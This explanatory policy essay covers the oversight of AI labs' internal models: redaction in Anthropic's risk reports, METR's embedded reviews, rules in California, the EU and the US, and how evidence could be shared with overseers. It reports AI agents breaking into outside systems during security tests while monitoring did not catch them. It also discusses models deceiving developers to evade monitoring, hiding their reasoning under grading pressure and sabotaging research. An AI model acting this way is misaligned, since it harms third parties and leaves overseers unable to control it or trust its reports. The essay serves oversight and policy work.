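In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, covering February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one.

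Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. That reason gets weaker as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

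Redaction can mislead readers even if there is a good reason for every cut. Suppose a company tests its monitor 20 times. The monitor catches the misbehaving agent in 14 tests and misses it in six. The company withholds five of the six misses, because describing them would show an attacker how to get past the monitor. The published results then show 14 catches in 15 tests, or 93 per cent, when the true figure is 70 per cent. The company could correct this by publishing the totals, which would help an attacker very little.

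For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's report, so they could find weaknesses in the report's argument but not facts it omitted. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The published review is critical, so Anthropic evidently did not use its veto to suppress criticism in this case. But someone who sees only published reviews can't tell whether a company has ever blocked one. The review also appeared 97 days after 15 July, the last date the report covers.

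A reviewer with its own evidence depends less on the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether its models could automate research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

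### Reviewers inside the company

For its next assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

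Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts could have helped most with this evidence, because they might have thought of an explanation that METR and Anthropic had missed.

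Anthropic's August report shows how much a small difference in wording can matter. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In Anthropic's defence, it also wrote in the private version that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the figure is unlikely to have been a valuable secret, since Anthropic let METR publish a similar one in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July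 models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Preparing for a review can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 traces for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests, and reported three. In August, while assembling traces to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million traces flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further cases as serious as the four.

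A small team can't check 481 million traces by reading them. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen traces and found nothing wrong, up to 0.3 per cent of all the traces, or about 1.4 million, could still contain problems, at 95 per cent confidence. Reviewers therefore need automated searches, and if the company's own model does the searching, they also have to test whether it flags misbehaviour by copies of itself.

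In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting access similar to that of employees. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the arrangement gives six people company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The published analysis can still contain redactions, as the November assessment showed.

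Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. But it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of AI for the assessment, and it published critical reports in October and November, after Gyges wrote. Those reports partly answer the objection about independence, but not the one about authority. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

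### Months of work before a release

Reviews of this kind matter most for internal deployment, a company's use of its own model for its own work. On 15 July Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one that its *Risk Report* (2026) calls Model 2. An internal model can run experiments, write the code that trains its successor and check other agents' work for months before any customer uses it. If it makes subtle mistakes or sabotages the work, later models may inherit the damage, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that.

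A few outside checks already cover internal models. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents used inside these companies run without the company's knowledge or control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can use such a statement to judge how far the published evidence supports the conclusions, without rivals learning anything useful.

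At a briefing on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, argued that companies use internal models with too few safeguards. Gioino (2026) reported the briefing for Fortune in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Chan and Manning's paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published the day before, warns of a future risk that AI could soon speed up its own development. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

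Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name any. OpenAI had already said that it intentionally left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring did not flag what they were doing. Anthropic had also acknowledged that its models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies.

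These incidents are weaker evidence about everyday research than they may seem. Companies normally switch off cyber safeguards when they test a model's hacking ability, because otherwise they would measure its refusals. Anthropic's August report contains an example closer to Chan's claim. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. One instance doesn't show how common the problem is, and the public has no way to find out.

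### What the rules require

Companies now have legal or voluntary duties in California, the United States as a whole and the European Union. Most begin when a company releases a model.

| Rule | Who sees what | When | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, release | The public sees a safety framework and a report on each new model | The report is due by the day of release | The company may redact trade secrets and security details |
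| California, internal use | A state office sees summaries of the company's risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Exempt from public records requests |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office sees the full framework and a report on each model | The framework within five working days of completion, the report by market launch | Officials must protect trade secrets, and public summaries may omit them |
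| US framework | The federal government gets access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | Terms unpublished, but general federal law protects trade secrets |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) is the only one of the three that requires regular reports on internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally without publishing a release report. But the company's safety framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal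 use, but the office does not receive the traces or test results behind the summary.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. From January 2027 the office will publish yearly anonymised totals. When a company redacts a public document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. It doesn't have to say whether the missing evidence would make the model look safer or more dangerous, which readers of Anthropic's August report most needed to know.

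The act also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a vague framework leaves little to enforce. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic's compliance framework for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when methods change every few months, but it also means California can't hold Anthropic to a specific test before it uses a model internally.

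Europe's regulator, the AI Office, gets more detail, but usually later. Companies that voluntarily sign the safety chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) send the office a report on each of the most capable models they make. The report outlines the model's training and covers any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The company may redact the report only if national security laws require it. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

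The code counts development before launch as part of a model's life, so companies are supposed to assess risks then too. However, a model that never reaches the market may be exempt. According to the introductory text of the EU's AI Act (2024), the rules on general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, if it doesn't affect people's rights. A lab could argue that its research model fits this description, though a regulator could reply that the model's research is essential to the products the lab sells.

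The US framework comes from an executive order of June 2026, which calls for voluntary government access to leading models before release and disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. So outsiders can't check what officials test, what they find or how they protect what companies show them. Federal officials do face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authorisation,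 and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information.

Suppose the invented agent lab starts using a new internal model on 1 January and releases it on 1 July. By about the end of March, California's office should receive a summary that covers the model's internal use. Under the AI Act, the lab must tell the European Commission within two weeks that the model has passed a computing threshold, but its full report isn't due until July. The US government may get access on 1 June, after the model has done 151 days of research. If the lab decides not to release the model, the summaries to California may be the only regular reports that anyone outside receives.

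### What each kind of evidence would give a rival

An overseer can learn whether a lab is careful without seeing every secret, because some of the most useful evidence about safety would barely help a competitor build a better model.

| Evidence | What an overseer learns | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | How often agents break rules or evade monitoring | Almost nothing |
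| Share of research done by AI | How much of the work people still direct and check | A rough idea of how well automation works; detailed figures also show priorities |
| Capability scores | Whether a model may be dangerous | What is achievable, and how far ahead the lab is |
| Traces | What agents actually did | Failed experiments and much of the lab's tacit knowledge |
| Training methods | Whether training could have caused or hidden misbehaviour | The research secret itself |

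Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen measures of automated research, several of which belong near the top of this table. They include the number of times AI systems tried to subvert research, how researchers divide their time, how a company divides its computing, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. Chan and colleagues rate ordinary capability scores as low in sensitivity, because companies like to publish good results, but warn that companies may omit bad ones. Scores for an unreleased model are more sensitive, since a rival could learn from them that a goal is within reach.

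A count of incidents means little by itself, because a lab with poor monitoring will find few. Chan and colleagues also propose telling a model to misbehave in a controlled test and measuring how often the lab's oversight catches it. If c is the number of real incidents found and d is the share caught in the test, a rough estimate of the true number is

c / d

Twelve detected incidents suggest a total of about 20 if the detection rate is 60 per cent, and about 60 if it is 20 per cent. These estimates assume that real misbehaviour is as easy to catch as staged misbehaviour, which may be optimistic. But publishing both the incident count and the detection rate would have given the public some information about the weakness that METR saw in Anthropic's withheld examples, without revealing a research secret.

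For more sensitive figures, the paper recommends confidential reports to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. Those totals protect companies only if enough of them take part. If k companies publish their average A, a company whose own figure is x can work out the average of the others:

(kA − x) / (k − 1)

A company can subtract its own data from a combined figure, which leaves its rival's exact figure if two companies are included and the average of its four rivals if five are. Figures on how labs divide their computing need the most care, because a sudden rise in the share used for reinforcement learning would show competitors where a lab expects progress.

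A lab can disclose some details of its training methods, such as whether and how often it graded a model's written reasoning, without revealing its training data or the settings that made the model capable. Overseers care about this because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report disclosed that training exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

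### Reasons for secrecy and reasons to doubt it

Anthropic's announcement about evaluators gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Security officials also worry about foreign theft, which was one reason some of them wanted AI research on code-breaking paused. Attackers also target reviewers such as METR. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. A lab that shares its traces with several reviewers has to rely on the security of each one.

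Critics reply that the same secrecy can hide poor safety work. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan said at the September briefing. When a company redacts a weakness in its monitoring, readers can't tell whether it is hiding the weakness from attackers, customers, or both. The company also decides what to redact, and it has an interest in looking careful. An independent referee with access to disputed passages would help by judging whether publishing each one would benefit a rival or an attacker, or only embarrass the company.

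In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a deeper objection to relying on trusted reviewers. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. Researchers need to argue over the evidence in public before they can agree on standards, and Cotra worries that people are talking about audits before enough of this work has been done. Her argument applies most strongly to evidence that experts interpret differently, which makes up much of what Anthropic redacted in November. It applies less to training settings, which other researchers may not need in order to judge whether a monitor works.

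### Ways to review a secret without publishing it

Cleared reviewers can see the most. A government or the lab has vetted them, and they face penalties if they disclose what they learn. They can read traces and training methods together and ask follow-up questions, so they have the best chance of noticing that a report leaves something out. But few people have both a clearance and the necessary knowledge of AI, and many of those people have worked for the companies or have friends there. Each additional reviewer also increases the risk of a leak.

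In a secure reading room, reviewers study documents on the lab's own computers and can't take copies away. This protects traces well, because no one can memorize millions of them, but a reviewer could remember a training recipe and write it down at home. The lab could let reviewers search the traces but keep the settings hidden, unless a particular concern depends on them. Reviewers would also need trustworthy tools inside the room. Chan called the AI tools that investigators had used on records of the Hugging Face incident "super, super unreliable".

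Delayed publication lets everyone examine the evidence once it has lost most of its commercial value. If a secret loses half its value every h months, the share left after D months is

2^(−D/h)

With h = 8, about 35 per cent is left after one year and 12.5 per cent after two. SB 53 already makes companies keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to release it later. Requiring release would discourage redactions made only to avoid embarrassment and let researchers check whether reviewers had judged correctly. Later release can't help anyone decide whether to stop a model in use today, and weaknesses that a lab hasn't fixed would have to stay secret for longer.

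Protected whistleblowing works without the company's cooperation. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while fixing a training program may have to rely on more general laws. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity does not cover giving the secret to a newspaper. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is therefore less well protected, and there are still few rules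 on internal deployment.
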